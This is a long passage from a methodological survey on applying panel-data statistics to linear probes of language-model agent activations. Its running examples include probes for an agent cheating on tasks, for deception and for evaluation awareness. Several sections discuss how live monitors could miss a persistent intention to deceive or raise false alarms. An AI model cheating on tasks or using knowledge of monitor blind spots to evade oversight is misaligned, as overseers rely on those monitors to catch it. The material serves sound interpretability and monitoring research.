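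Sampling noise alone can make two estimates of the same vector nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions, so a low cosine between the within-episode and between-episode directions does not by itself prove that they differ. To account for this noise, the researcher splits the episodes into halves and fits both directions in each half. Suppose the two within-episode directions have a cosine of 0.4 and the two between-episode directions have a cosine of 0.9. If all four estimate the same vector, a within-episode direction from one half and a between-episode direction from the other should have a cosine of about √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6. A much lower value, such as 0.1, would indicate that the within-episode and between-episode directions disagree.

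If the between-episode and within-episode directions agree, a large run-level confound is unlikely, unless it happens to point along v. Agreement does not rule out a confound that operates at both levels, such as a tool that the agent uses whenever it cheats. If the directions disagree, the between-episode direction may contain a run-level confound, the within-episode direction may contain something that changes during the run, or the label may refer to different things at the two levels, such as a lasting intention and a single act. The Hausman test, used with mixed models, is a formal version of this comparison.

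Transfer tests give more information than the angle between the two directions. The researcher uses the between-episode direction to rank steps within held-out episodes, and the within-episode direction to rank held-out episodes by their share of positive steps. If the between-episode direction ranks steps well, it contains the concept, though it may contain other things too. If it scores near 0.5 while the within-episode direction ranks steps well, it mostly represents differences between runs. If the within-episode direction fails to rank episodes, the result is harder to interpret, because the episodes' shifts along v can spoil the ranking even when the direction is correct.

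The last test is a power calculation. If a score carries no information about the label within episodes, the standard deviation of its within-episode AUROC is

√(Σ P_i N_i (P_i + N_i + 1) / 12) / Σ P_i N_i

where P_i and N_i are the numbers of positive and negative steps. Thirty runs with two positive and eighteen negative steps each give 0.040. The smallest AUROC that a two-sided 5 percent test would detect 80 percent of the time is 0.5 plus 2.80 times this value, or about 0.61. Runs of similar neighboring steps usually raise that limit. A centered probe that scores 0.55 on such data has neither shown a signal nor ruled one out.

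### Retraining on centered activations

A pooled probe that fails within units may have missed a signal that another probe could find. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested this using 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, at each of 128 math problems. Four tokens into an attempt, a probe on the model's hidden states predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect attempts, the same probe scored 0.496 (95 percent interval 0.466 to 0.527).

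Bulut then subtracted each problem's mean and trained a new probe on the centered states. It scored 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) after 32. The signal within problems was weak on average and mostly absent at the start.

Results differed widely between problems. On three of the 22 problems, probes trained separately for each problem reached 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. The three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they had little effect on the average, which was weighted by failures.

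The gap between pooled and within-question scores also appears for simpler predictors. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one measure of a model's certainty correctly ranked 80.1 percent of pairs from different questions but only 58.3 percent of pairs from the same question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) likewise reports that predictions of correct answers are much less accurate within questions.

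### Difficult tasks and failing runs

In October 2026, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied the same question in agents. Scores based only on each task's failure rate had done well on pooled runs but could not distinguish between runs of the same task. To test whether activations contain more information than the failure rate, they used runs of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had each attempted the same 500 software tasks ten times. Laguna both succeeded and failed on 203 tasks, and Qwen on 174. A limit on run length, needed to save memory, reduced Laguna's 203 tasks to 142.

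They cut the runs after one, three, five and ten turns and replayed them through the model that produced them. They then trained logistic probes on the last token's activation at several layers and always tested them on new tasks. Each run has a single outcome, success or failure, so the task was the smallest unit they could hold fixed.

The probes averaged a within-task AUROC of 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one setting remained significant after correction for multiple tests, a Qwen setting with an AUROC of 0.551. For Laguna, the pooled AUROC was 0.107 higher than the within-task one. The same activations identified the code repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and explained up to 98 percent of the variance in run length.

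The study has good evidence that a lack of data alone does not explain these weak scores. With 142 mixed tasks, the standard error for Laguna was 0.0193, so the researchers could expect to detect an AUROC of 0.554 or more. A weaker signal, such as 0.53, remains possible. The researchers also refitted a predictor after corrupting known fractions of the success labels, and concluded that the actual rate of label errors was too low to hide an AUROC near 0.60. A feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000, which shows that the probing method could find a signal.

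They did not center the activations before training, so their probes may have learned difficulty at the expense of a weaker signal within tasks. Two results make a large missed signal less likely. A model trained directly on same-task comparisons in another collection reached only 0.526 to 0.547 in the first five turns, though it used observable features instead of activations. Bulut's centered probe also found little early in an attempt. (Labelbox's centered probes for shortcuts did only slightly better.)

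Run-specific information appears later. On a fixed set of 63,657 runs, a predictor based on observable features improved from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were easier to predict for weaker agents. Among 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

The study concludes that early warnings about a particular run are weak. This may not be true of concepts that occur at a single step, such as overwriting a file. An overwrite is at most a few tokens away, whereas a run's eventual failure may depend on events that have not happened yet.

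### Prediction and naming

Task difficulty is a confound when interpreting what a direction represents, but it can be very useful for prediction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed Qwen's runs with a budget of two million tokens. Choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token yielded 162 solved tasks, compared with 53 when the agent worked through the tasks in turn. In a similar test on Laguna's runs, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs brought no improvement; it would have needed a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 to help. Centering the scores by task would have removed the information that was useful for choosing tasks.

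Which signal to keep depends on how the prediction will be used. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish three causes of failure in coding agents. If the issue is too hard, it makes sense to stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, it makes sense to switch to a stronger one. A retry makes sense only if the run went wrong by chance. In their data, differences between issues accounted for 64 to 82 percent of the variance in the predictors' scores. A high score therefore usually meant a hard issue, where a retry is least likely to work.

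Their results also show that holding the task fixed may not be enough. Within issues, the predictors had an AUROC of about 0.60, but this came partly from recognizing the model rather than from information about the run. They ranked 68 to 69 percent of pairs correctly when the weaker model had failed and only 42 percent when the stronger one had. A score based only on the model's name reached 0.72. When the data include several models, the unit has to be the combination of issue and model.

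Even for prediction, differences between runs help only while they remain correlated with the concept. A monitor that flags coding runs because the agent used to cheat on them will raise false alarms once the agent stops cheating.

Calling a direction "cheating" means claiming that activations move along it when the agent cheats and everything else stays the same. Differences between episodes cannot support this claim, because they mix v with the episodes' shifts. Accurate prediction cannot support it either, as the coordinate for code showed. To test the claim, the researcher should rely on variation within episodes.

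A concept that never varies within a run, such as a persona or goal, has to be studied with an experiment. If the researcher assigns it to runs at random, it has no systematic relation to the task, so the difference in activations between the two groups of runs estimates its effect without episode-level centering. The only remaining confounds are other differences between the assigned prompts.

| Finding or aim | Most likely reading | What to do |
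|---|---|---|
| The label never changes within a run | Centering removes the concept | Assign the concept at random, vary the prompts, and center by task or question if at all |
| The within-episode share is small, or few runs have both labels | Too little information remains | Collect more mixed runs and draw no conclusion from a weak probe |
| Two judges agree on raw labels but not on centered ones | Label errors dominate the variation within runs | Relabel the mixed runs before blaming a confound |
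| The share is large, the labels are reliable, and a probe retrained on centered data stays near 0.5 with a narrow interval | The pooled probe mostly represented differences between runs | Do not name the direction after the concept |
| The within-episode and between-episode directions agree and transfer both ways | No large run-level confound, though both may share another | Use the pooled direction after checking for confounds at the level of steps |
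| The within-episode direction works, but the between-episode one does not rank steps | A run-level confound, or a different concept at the level of runs | Use the within-episode direction and check what else changes during a run |
| The aim is to choose among tasks or runs | Differences between runs are useful information | Keep them, and compare the probe with a baseline that knows only the task and the model |

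## Confounds that change during an episode

Subtracting an episode's mean removes only what is constant during the run. In the model of one activation, step t still contains

(c_it − p_i)v + (g_t − ḡ) + (u_it − ū_i)

where the bars mark averages over the episode. If an agent cheats mostly toward the end of its runs, the effect of being near the end, g_t − ḡ, becomes part of the within-episode direction along with v. A within-episode AUROC won't reveal this, because it also compares late steps with early ones.

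### What still differs between steps

Activations encode the step number very accurately. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B in ALFWorld, a text-based environment where an agent does household tasks, and fitted a linear regression to predict the step number from the activation. It explained 99.8 percent of the variance at layer 8 and 97.8 percent at layer 32. A probe for any concept that tends to occur late in an episode could therefore do well by detecting only the step number.

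The effect of position is not always gradual. When Mehta and Datta deleted the plan, the activations changed by an average cosine distance of 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In an exploratory test on Qwen3-32B, the change grew over the run.

Context length is related to the step number but not determined by it, since one tool call may return a single word and the next a thousand lines. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that activations on ordinary text spread over more dimensions as the text gets longer. The activations of the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance in the current token's activation.

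The type of tool an agent uses also changes from step to step. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), the average activation over a few example requests was enough to predict which tool a model would call. Adding the difference between two such averages switched the call to the chosen tool for 56 to 78 percent of held-out tool pairs, depending on the model. If an agent cheats mainly by editing files, the within-episode direction for cheating will partly represent use of the file editor.

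Nearness to the next action was the confound behind Meek and colleagues' approach-to-action axis. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives independent evidence for this confound. It grouped gpt-oss-20b's reasoning sentences by their activations and found that the mix of groups changes substantially once the model has committed to an action.

Finally, an agent reacts to the results of its earlier steps. In *The Value Axis* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrote paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, with only +1 or −1 as feedback. Comparing its activations before and after it found the criterion gave a direction that indicates whether the model is on the right track. Agents may well cheat after a series of failures, in which case their cheating steps will also differ from their honest ones along this direction.

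### Removing the effect of position

If position has the same effect in every episode, the researcher can subtract the average activation at each step number as well as the episode's mean. For episodes of equal length, Bonhomme (2025), in *Back to Feedback*, gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

h_it − h̄_i − h̄_t + h̄

where h̄_t is the mean over all episodes at step t and h̄ is the overall mean. The labels need the same treatment. When episodes differ in length, a regression with one intercept per episode and one per step number does the job.

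Subtracting the average across episodes at each step number handles position effects of any shape, but it relies on the concept starting at different times in different episodes. Suppose every episode has twenty steps and the concept is present in the last five. The label's average at each step number then equals the label, so the subtraction leaves zero everywhere. If the concept starts at step 6 in half of the episodes and at step 16 in the rest, and lasts until the end, a third of the label's within-episode variance remains.

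Position may also affect some runs more than others. The researcher can then fit a straight line to each episode and keep the deviations from it. This works even if the concept always starts at the same step, but it still removes much of the signal. In the twenty-step example, the positive steps have an average step number of 18, compared with 10.5 for the whole episode. The label's covariance with the step number is 0.25 × 7.5 = 1.875, and the two variances are 0.1875 and 33.25, so the correlation is

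1.875 / √(0.1875 × 33.25) = 0.75

The squared correlation is 0.56, so removing the linear trend removes 56 percent of the label variation left after centering. With the remaining 44 percent, the researcher needs about 2.3 times as many episodes for the same precision. Detrending only the activations also shortens the difference in means to 44 percent of its length, for the same reason that centering only the activations does.

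A concept can realistically switch on abruptly. *From Drift to Snap*, a student's exploratory study of 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B, found that the model began to violate its instructions suddenly rather than gradually, around turn 10.

Removing a linear trend can even make contamination worse for such a concept. The detrended label has the right sign at step 15 (−0.50) and step 16 (0.44), but it is also 0.29 at step 1, so the regression treats the first step somewhat like a positive one. A coordinate that equals 1 at the first step, where the agent has no history yet, and 0 afterward gets a weight of −0.07 in the extracted direction with centering alone, but 0.17 with centering and detrending. Leaving out the first step, or giving it its own intercept, solves this particular problem.

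Matching on position requires no assumption about the shape of the effect. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this by training a separate probe for each turn at which they cut the runs. Runs at the same turn can still have contexts of different lengths, so their run-length baseline used the token position and its logarithm as well as the number of turns. Two steps of one episode never have the same position, so matching allows only comparisons between episodes, which the shifts a_i again confound. Using repeated runs of the same task limits this confounding.

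The regression can also include context length, tool type and recent errors as explanatory variables. But the choice of tool may be part of the concept. If editing the tests is how the agent cheats, comparing only steps that use the same tool removes some of the difference between cheating and honest work.

### What linear removal leaves

*Goal-Drift Probes* tests whether a probe's predictions depend on the step number. A linear probe on the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent working on ALFWorld tasks predicted failure three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989. Removing all linear information about the step number from the activations left the AUROC at 0.939 or higher at every layer.

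So the probe did not depend on a direction along which activations change steadily with the step number. Linear removal makes each coordinate uncorrelated with the step number, but the step number can still completely determine an uncorrelated coordinate. In a twenty-step episode, for example, the squared distance from the middle, (t − 10.5)², rises equally toward both ends, so its correlation with the step number is zero and linear removal leaves it unchanged. If the concept is present only in the last five steps, this coordinate detects it with an AUROC of 0.83. Mehta and Datta partly guarded against this by including the squared step number in their baseline.

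Nonlinear effects of position matter for predicting failure because failed runs often last longer. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding runs that found an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. If most failures in ALFWorld happen when the agent runs out of steps, "three steps before failure" is nearly always the same late step number, and a probe could predict failure by detecting that number.

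Removing the step number also leaves the episode's shift in place. The same activations predicted which task the agent was working on with 83.4 percent balanced accuracy, so the probe could have used differences in difficulty between tasks. The probe generalized well, with an average AUROC of 0.99 on held-out types of task and 0.88 to 0.91 on two newly collected sets of runs. Memorized failure rates cannot explain the result on new types of task, but a general signal of difficulty or of running out of time might. Comparing failed and successful runs of the same task at the same step would test both explanations.

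### How the choice of trend changes the result

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on what the researcher subtracts. The study sampled posts from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, about every six hours for two months. It used a separate small model's embeddings of the posts' text, not the agents' activations, but the statistical problem is the same as in one very long episode.

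Kopteva divided each sample into three groups by the age of the posts and averaged the embeddings in each group. The averages from consecutive samples, six hours apart, had a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Most of this similarity came from a component that all the averages shared, so it does not by itself show that the conversation hardly changed between samples. Subtracting the mean over the two months, the equivalent of centering an episode, lowered the similarity to 0.36–0.39. Subtracting a separate mean for each month, or a linear trend from each coordinate, lowered it further, to 0.26–0.32.

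The slower changes were more sensitive to the choice of correction. For samples about three to four days apart, the similarity was 0.19 after subtracting the overall mean and 0.07 to 0.09 after either of the stronger corrections. About half or more of the apparent long-term persistence therefore came from a difference between April and May or from gradual drift.

Detrending can also suggest a pattern that another reasonable correction removes. Kopteva measured the similarity among posts within each sample and tracked it over time. After subtracting a linear trend, values five to six days apart had a correlation of −0.16 (95 percent interval −0.30 to −0.03), as if the platform alternated between more and less uniform periods. After subtracting monthly means instead, the correlation was −0.003, so Kopteva did not interpret the pattern as a cycle. A researcher with long agent runs can make the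 same check by comparing the results after subtracting a linear trend with those after subtracting separate means for the early and late parts of each run.

### Feedback from activations to later labels

Centering has another weakness that adjusting for position does not fix. An episode's mean includes its later steps, which depend on what happened in the earlier ones.

The fixed-effects regression gives the right answer on average if the labels are strictly exogenous, meaning that the error at each step, u_it, is unrelated to the labels at all steps of the episode, including later ones. Bonhomme argues that economists assume this far too readily. For example, workers often enter a training program after their earnings dip, so an unusually bad year makes training the next year more likely. A weaker condition, sequential exogeneity, requires only that the error be unrelated to current and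 earlier labels, so it allows feedback, where an error affects later labels.

Agents almost certainly create feedback loops, because their activations at one step determine what they write and which tools they call, and the results shape what they do next.

Suppose one coordinate is 1 or −1 at random at every step, whether or not the agent is cheating. The agent cheats at the first step with probability 0.5. After that, it cheats with probability 0.8 if the coordinate was 1 at the previous step, and 0.2 if it was −1. The coordinate has the same average at cheating steps and honest steps, so the pooled difference in means correctly gives it a weight of zero. With ten-step episodes, the fixed-effects regression gives it a weight of −0.12.

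The error arises because an episode that happens to have many 1s also tends to have more cheating. Its mean on this coordinate is high, and subtracting a high mean pushes its many cheating steps below zero. In this example, the bias is

−κ / (T p(1 − p))

where κ is the covariance between the coordinate and the label at the next step, here 0.3, and T is the number of steps. Bonhomme shows that feedback generally causes a bias roughly proportional to 1/T. With fifty steps, the −0.12 shrinks to −0.024. For long runs, this bias is likely to matter much less than the effects of position, but with five or ten steps it can be substantial.

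The best-known case is Nickell bias. Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, derived it for regressions of an outcome on its own previous value, with a separate intercept for each unit. If the true coefficient is β and each unit has T time steps, the leading term of the bias is −(1 + β)/T. A researcher might run such a regression on a probe's step-by-step scores to find out how long a state such as frustration persists in an agent. If the true coefficient is 0.5, the estimate will be about 0.35 for episodes of ten steps, 0.43 for twenty and 0.47 for fifty.

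Collecting more episodes does not reduce this bias, but it does shrink the standard error, so the wrong answer looks more certain. *xtlp* (2026), which presents a command for such regressions in the statistics program Stata, gives the ratio of bias to standard error as on the order of √(N/T) for N units observed over T time steps each. With four times as many episodes of the same length, the ratio doubles. The paper also explains that the bias can arise even when the explanatory variables do not include a previous outcome.

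Its remedy is the split-panel jackknife. The researcher fits the regression to the full episodes, then separately to their first halves and their second halves. Each half has half as many steps, so its estimate has about twice the bias. Doubling the full estimate and subtracting the average of the two half estimates cancels the 1/T term. In the cheating example, the full estimate is −0.12 and both half estimates are −0.24, so the corrected value is 2 × (−0.12) − (−0.24) = 0.

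Feedback can also determine how long an episode lasts, because an agent stops when it thinks it has finished, and that judgment depends on its earlier activations. *Inference for Fixed Effects Estimators when Panels are Unbalanced* (2026) shows that if past outcomes affect which periods are observed, the estimate can be biased even when the explanatory variables are strictly exogenous. Cutting all runs to the same length removes this source of bias only if every run reaches that length.

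Labels can also affect later activations, which causes a similar problem. A cheating step stays in the agent's context, so it can affect the activations at the next step even if the agent is now working honestly. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (Klosin, 2024) shows that centering gives biased estimates when past outcomes affect current ones and the regression omits them, even if the treatment is random. In a reanalysis of how temperature affects national income, accounting for past income lowered the estimated effect by 10 percent for growth and 120 percent for the level of income. A separate time trend for each country does not solve the problem, because a trend does not describe how one year affects the next.

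Klosin includes the past outcome and then corrects the resulting Nickell bias. Here the past outcome is the whole previous activation, which is seldom practical to include because it has thousands of coordinates. Including the previous step's label is easier and captures the most direct effect of earlier cheating, provided that the effect fades after one step.

### Which mean to subtract

The researcher can avoid bias from feedback by choosing a baseline that leaves out earlier steps. Mikusheva, Sølvsten and Jing (2025), in *Estimation and exclusion restrictions in clustered linear models*, subtract the mean of the current and all later steps from each observation, a method often called forward deviations. If h*_it and c*_it are the activation and label after this subtraction, the estimate is

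Σ c_it h*_it / Σ c_it c*_it

Each term in the sums is multiplied by the original label c_it because, under sequential exogeneity, that label is unrelated to the current and later errors, which are the only errors left in h*_it. The method therefore handles feedback from activations to later labels, but not the effect of a label on later activations, which would still be in the baseline.

Robustness to feedback moderately reduces the effective number of observations. Under simple assumptions, Mikusheva and colleagues calculate that an episode of T steps contributes the equivalent of T − 1 − (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) observations instead of T − 1. For twenty steps, this is 16.4 instead of 19.

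A live monitor cannot use forward deviations, since it has not seen the later steps. Nor can it use the full episode's mean. It can subtract a running mean of the steps so far, or just the previous step. These are poor choices for finding the direction, because they compare each step with the earlier ones that influenced its label. In the ten-step cheating example, where the correct weight is zero, centering both the activations and the labels gives:

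| Baseline | Estimated weight | Available to a live monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the full episode | −0.12 | No |
| Running mean of earlier steps | −0.16 | Yes |
| Previous step only | −0.60 | Yes |
| Mean of current and later steps | 0 | No |

The error from using only the previous step does not shrink in longer episodes. Bonhomme likewise notes that, under feedback, estimates from differences between neighboring periods generally stay wrong no matter how many periods there are.

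The running mean works better for scoring than for fitting. In the example where the concept starts at step 16 of 20, the running mean contains none of v at step 16, so the concept appears in the score at full strength. By step 20, four of the nineteen earlier steps are positive, and 79 percent of v remains after subtraction. Subtracting the full episode's mean would leave 75 percent at each of the five positive steps. But if the agent cheats from the first step, subtracting the running mean removes the concept completely. The running mean is also noisy early in the episode. If the noise is independent across steps, subtracting the running mean doubles the variance of the score at step 2 but adds only 11 percent at step 10.

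Lubana and colleagues developed a more flexible version of this idea. Their method learns to predict the current activation from earlier ones, then splits the current activation into a predictable part and a new part. The predictable part captures slowly changing information, such as the topic, and the new part captures what the current token adds. Since the prediction uses only earlier activations, a monitor could compute it during a run. But a persistent intention to deceive would probably be in the predictable part, so a monitor that kept only the new part could miss it.

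Subtracting a running mean does not remove a steady trend. If a coordinate rises by 1 at each step, the mean of the earlier steps is t/2 below the current value at step t, so the difference grows throughout the run. A monitor can first subtract the average effect of each step number, measured on training runs, and then subtract the running mean of the result. The concept direction can come from completed runs, using forward deviations, but the alarm threshold should come from scores computed the way the monitor will compute them.

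## Mixed models, episode means as predictors, and logistic probes

Centering subtracts an episode's entire mean, which discards any information about the concept in the differences between episodes. A mixed model subtracts only part of the mean, so it keeps some of that information. Whether the information is worth keeping depends on an assumption that an episode-level confound violates.

### A random intercept as partial centering

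Take one number recorded at every step, such as a single coordinate of the activation, and call it y_it. A mixed model with a random intercept is

y_it = μ + c_it β + a_i + u_it

This model has the same form as the fixed-effects regression, but the episode shifts a_i are now draws from one distribution with mean zero and variance s_a. The software estimates that single variance instead of hundreds of separate intercepts. The step-level noise u_it has variance s_u.

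If the variances are known, the researcher can fit the model by subtracting a fraction of the episode's mean from the outcome, the label and the constant, and then running an ordinary regression. For an episode of T steps, the fraction is

1 − √(s_u / (s_u + T s_a))

With s_u = 4 and s_a = 1, the fraction is 0.5 for a twelve-step episode and 0.75 for a sixty-step one. As episodes get longer, it approaches 1, which is full centering. If episodes do not differ, s_a and the fraction are both zero, and the regression pools the steps.

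An episode's mean error has variance s_a + s_u/T because all its steps share a_i. Without that shared term, the steps would be independent and the variance would be s_u/T. Subtracting the fraction above reduces the variance of the mean error to s_u/T, so we can use ordinary least squares as if the steps were independent.

The resulting slope is a weighted average of the within-episode and between-episode slopes. Compared with pooling, the mixed model multiplies the weight of the between-episode variation by s_u / (s_u + T s_a), which is 0.25 in the twelve-step case and 0.0625 in the sixty-step case. The mixed model still uses runs in which the agent always cheats or never cheats, which centering discards. This can make the estimate much more precise when few runs contain both labels.

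However, the model assumes that the a_i are unrelated to the labels. An episode-level confound violates this assumption and biases the between-episode slope, and part of that bias carries over into the mixed model's estimate.

In the coding and booking example, pooling gives the coordinate for code a weight of 0.6 in the direction for cheating, although the correct weight is zero. Suppose each step also adds independent noise with variance 1 to that coordinate. With many ten-step runs, a random-intercept model fitted by maximum likelihood gives the coordinate a weight of 0.29. With sixty-step runs and the same shares of cheating, the weight is 0.06. So the model removes only about half of the confound in short runs, but most of it in long ones.

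Part of the error comes from estimating the variances. The label already accounts for some of the difference between coding and booking runs, so the software underestimates s_a and subtracts too little. With the true variances, the weight in ten-step runs would be 0.23.

### The episode's mean label

The remedy came from the economist behind the farm example. Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*, let the shifts depend on each unit's average of the explanatory variables. For agent runs, this means adding the episode's share of positive steps as a second predictor:

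y_it = μ + c_it β + p_i γ + a_i + u_it

The slope β now exactly equals the slope from centering. The two label terms sum to (c_it − p_i)β + p_i(β + γ). The centered label c_it − p_i averages zero in every episode, so it cannot correlate with anything that is constant within an episode. β therefore stays the same whatever fraction of the mean the model subtracts. Baltagi and Wansbeek (2025) call this equivalence one of the best-known results in panel econometrics in *The Basics of the Mundlak and Chamberlain Projections*.

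The coefficient γ is the between-episode slope minus the within-episode slope. For the two episodes A and B, the between-episode direction was (6.67, 1) and the within-episode direction was (0, 1), so γ is (6.67, 0), which lies along the contamination and has no concept component. In real data, γ also includes any difference between the two slopes that has another cause, such as label errors.

The result extends to other designs. Wooldridge (2019), in *Correlated random effects models with unbalanced panels*, adapts the approach to units with different numbers of observations, which matters here because agent runs nearly always differ in length. Baltagi (2023), in *The two-way Mundlak estimator*, shows that it also works with effects for both units and time periods if the model includes averages over each. For agents, the extra predictor is the average label at each step number, which removes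 a position effect that all runs share.

The equality can fail if the model also allows for errors that persist from one step to the next. Baltagi and Liu (2026), in *The Mundlak Estimator in a Panel Data Model with Serially Correlated Error*, show this for several common forms of persistence, including one in which each error is a fraction of the previous error plus new noise. Errors in agent runs are likely to persist across neighboring steps. A researcher who wants the centered slope can keep the plain random intercept and use standard errors that account for the persistence.

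### The Hausman test

If the random-intercept assumption holds, the fixed-effects slope and the mixed model's slope (without the mean label) estimate the same quantity, and the mixed model's estimate is more precise. If the assumption fails, they estimate different quantities. The Hausman test divides the squared difference between the two estimates by the difference between their variances and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution.

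Suppose the fixed-effects slope is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, and the mixed-model slope is 0.68 with a standard error of 0.06. The slopes differ by 0.18, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.0100 − 0.0036) = 0.08. The statistic is (0.18/0.08)² = 5.1, above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84, so the test rejects the assumption.

With a quarter as many episodes, both standard errors would double. The statistic would fall to 1.3, so the test would not reject, even though the bias would be just as large. A researcher who uses the mixed model whenever the test fails to reject will therefore tend to keep the biased slope in small studies, where the test has little power.

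The variance formula also requires the mixed model's assumptions about its errors to be correct. If the noise differs between runs or persists between steps, subtracting one estimate's variance from the other's no longer gives the variance of the difference between the estimates, and in a finite sample the result can even be negative. Testing whether γ is zero avoids this problem because the researcher can use clustered standard errors. Stata's blog describes this version of the test and derives it from the same equation as Mundlak's.

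Neither version can certify the fixed-effects slope, because a confound that operates at both levels can leave γ at zero.

### Fixed effects or a mixed model

Economists mostly use fixed effects without further debate. Bellemare and Millimet (2025), in *Retrospectives*, credit Mundlak's 1978 article with settling the argument between the two camps. They attribute the later dominance of fixed effects to the "Credibility Revolution", economists' turn toward research designs that can support causal claims. Millimet and Bellemare (2023), in *Fixed Effects and Causal Inference*, call fixed effects the default method across many disciplines. Fixed effects are attractive because the regression needs no assumption about how the shifts relate to the labels.

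Mixed models are more common in education, geography and epidemiology, and some of their advocates argue that they are nearly always the better choice. Adding each episode's mean label as a predictor makes the mixed model's within-episode slope equal to the fixed-effects slope, which removes the usual objection to mixed models. The mixed model can also estimate the effect of something that stays constant during an episode, such as the system prompt, and can let the concept's effect vary between episodes.

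These advocates also object that fixed effects can leave the research question unanswered. In studies of democracy and war, countries that never change their form of government contribute nothing to the estimate for democracy. Fixed effects can therefore show no relation even if long-standing democracies are more peaceful. Similarly, a run in which the persona never changes contributes nothing to the estimate for that persona.

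The mixed model does give an estimate in such cases, but confounders such as the length of the persona prompts can still bias it. Including the episode's mean label as a predictor removes episode-level confounding only from the within-episode slope. Advocates of the mixed model accept that omitted variables can still bias higher-level effects (here, episode-level ones), but they consider these effects too informative to discard.

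Both sides of the dispute would report the same within slope, so it hardly matters for finding a concept direction from labeled steps, but it does matter when the researcher also wants to know how runs differ. McNeish and Kelley (2019) compare the two frameworks for psychologists and discuss how to combine features of both in one model.

### Slopes that differ between episodes

A random slope lets the concept's effect vary:

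y_it = μ + c_it (β + b_i) + p_i γ + a_i + u_it

Here b_i is the difference between episode i's slope and the average slope β. The variance of the b_i shows how reliably the concept moves the score. If the slopes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2 percent of episodes have a negative slope, meaning the score falls when the concept appears. If the standard deviation is 1, this happens in 16 percent of episodes, and the score would be a poor monitor even though the average slope is the same.

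A random slope also offers a compromise between the fixed-effects regression's weights and equal weights for all runs. The weight of a run's own difference in means is now one over

s_b + s_u / (T_i p_i(1 − p_i))

where s_b is the variance of the slopes. Take again a run with 25 cheating steps out of 50 and a run with only one out of 50. The regression weights are 93 and 7 percent. With s_u = 4 and s_b = 1, they become 79 and 21 percent. If s_b is zero, the formula gives the regression weights, and as s_b grows, the weights become equal.

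The random-slope model also assumes that the concept's effect in each run, b_i, is independent of how often the concept occurs in that run, p_i. If the effect is stronger in runs where the concept occurs more often, this assumption fails and the weighted average will be skewed toward one kind of run. Adding the product of the centered label and p_i as a predictor tests for this.

Estimating the variance of the slopes takes a lot of data per run. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with 1,200 conversations in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They had four language models play students with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) for 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated the symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The mixed models gave each conversation its own intercept and its own slope over time.

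The ratings fell as the models drifted out of character. After the second rating, the decline was 2.39 points per rating without a reminder, but only 0.32 points when another model watched the conversation and wrote instructions about the symptoms that had faded. The random-intercept assumption is fairly safe for this comparison because the researchers assigned the same number of conversations to each condition. That reason doesn't apply to ordinary agent runs, where nobody assigns which steps involve cheating.

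Several of the fits were singular, meaning the software estimated some variance as zero or some correlation as exactly 1 or −1. Seven ratings per conversation are probably too few to tell a conversation's own slope from noise. Leins and colleagues refitted the singular models without a correlation between intercepts and slopes, and the average slopes did not change. They conclude that the average slopes are numerically stable but do not claim the same for every variance. The share of runs in which a direction fails depends on the variance of the slopes, so a singular fit is a poor basis for estimating that share.

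### Prompts that recur across runs

Steps are nested in episodes, but prompts, tasks and models are often crossed, as when each model attempts every task or each prompt appears with every model. A mixed model with crossed effects has a separate random effect for each of these factors and, where the data allow, for their combinations. *The multidimensional Mundlak estimator* (Baltagi, 2024) extends the method of adding group means as predictors to more than two sets of effects.

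Centering removes the intercept of a prompt that stays fixed during a run, but the concept's effect may still depend on the prompt. If every episode uses the same system prompt, running more episodes will not help measure how much the direction depends on that prompt.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured this dependence for probes of whether a model represents a prompt as a test. The direction for such a probe is usually the difference between mean activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Two directions computed from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while the average cosine between directions from different pairs was 0.37.

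Noël then used 400 labeled prompts to score each direction by how far its AUROC at the best layer was from 0.5. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the framings. Two published studies had reported correlations of opposite sign, and both fall within this range.

To find out what the score measures, Noël split its variance among models, framings, test items and their combinations. The reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

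s_m / (s_m + s_mw/k + s_mi/n + s_r/(kn))

where s_m is the variance between models, s_mw the variance from models responding differently to different framings, s_mi the same for test items, and s_r the remainder. The researcher averages over k pairs of framings and n sets of items. With one of each, the reliability was 0.018. Adding unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

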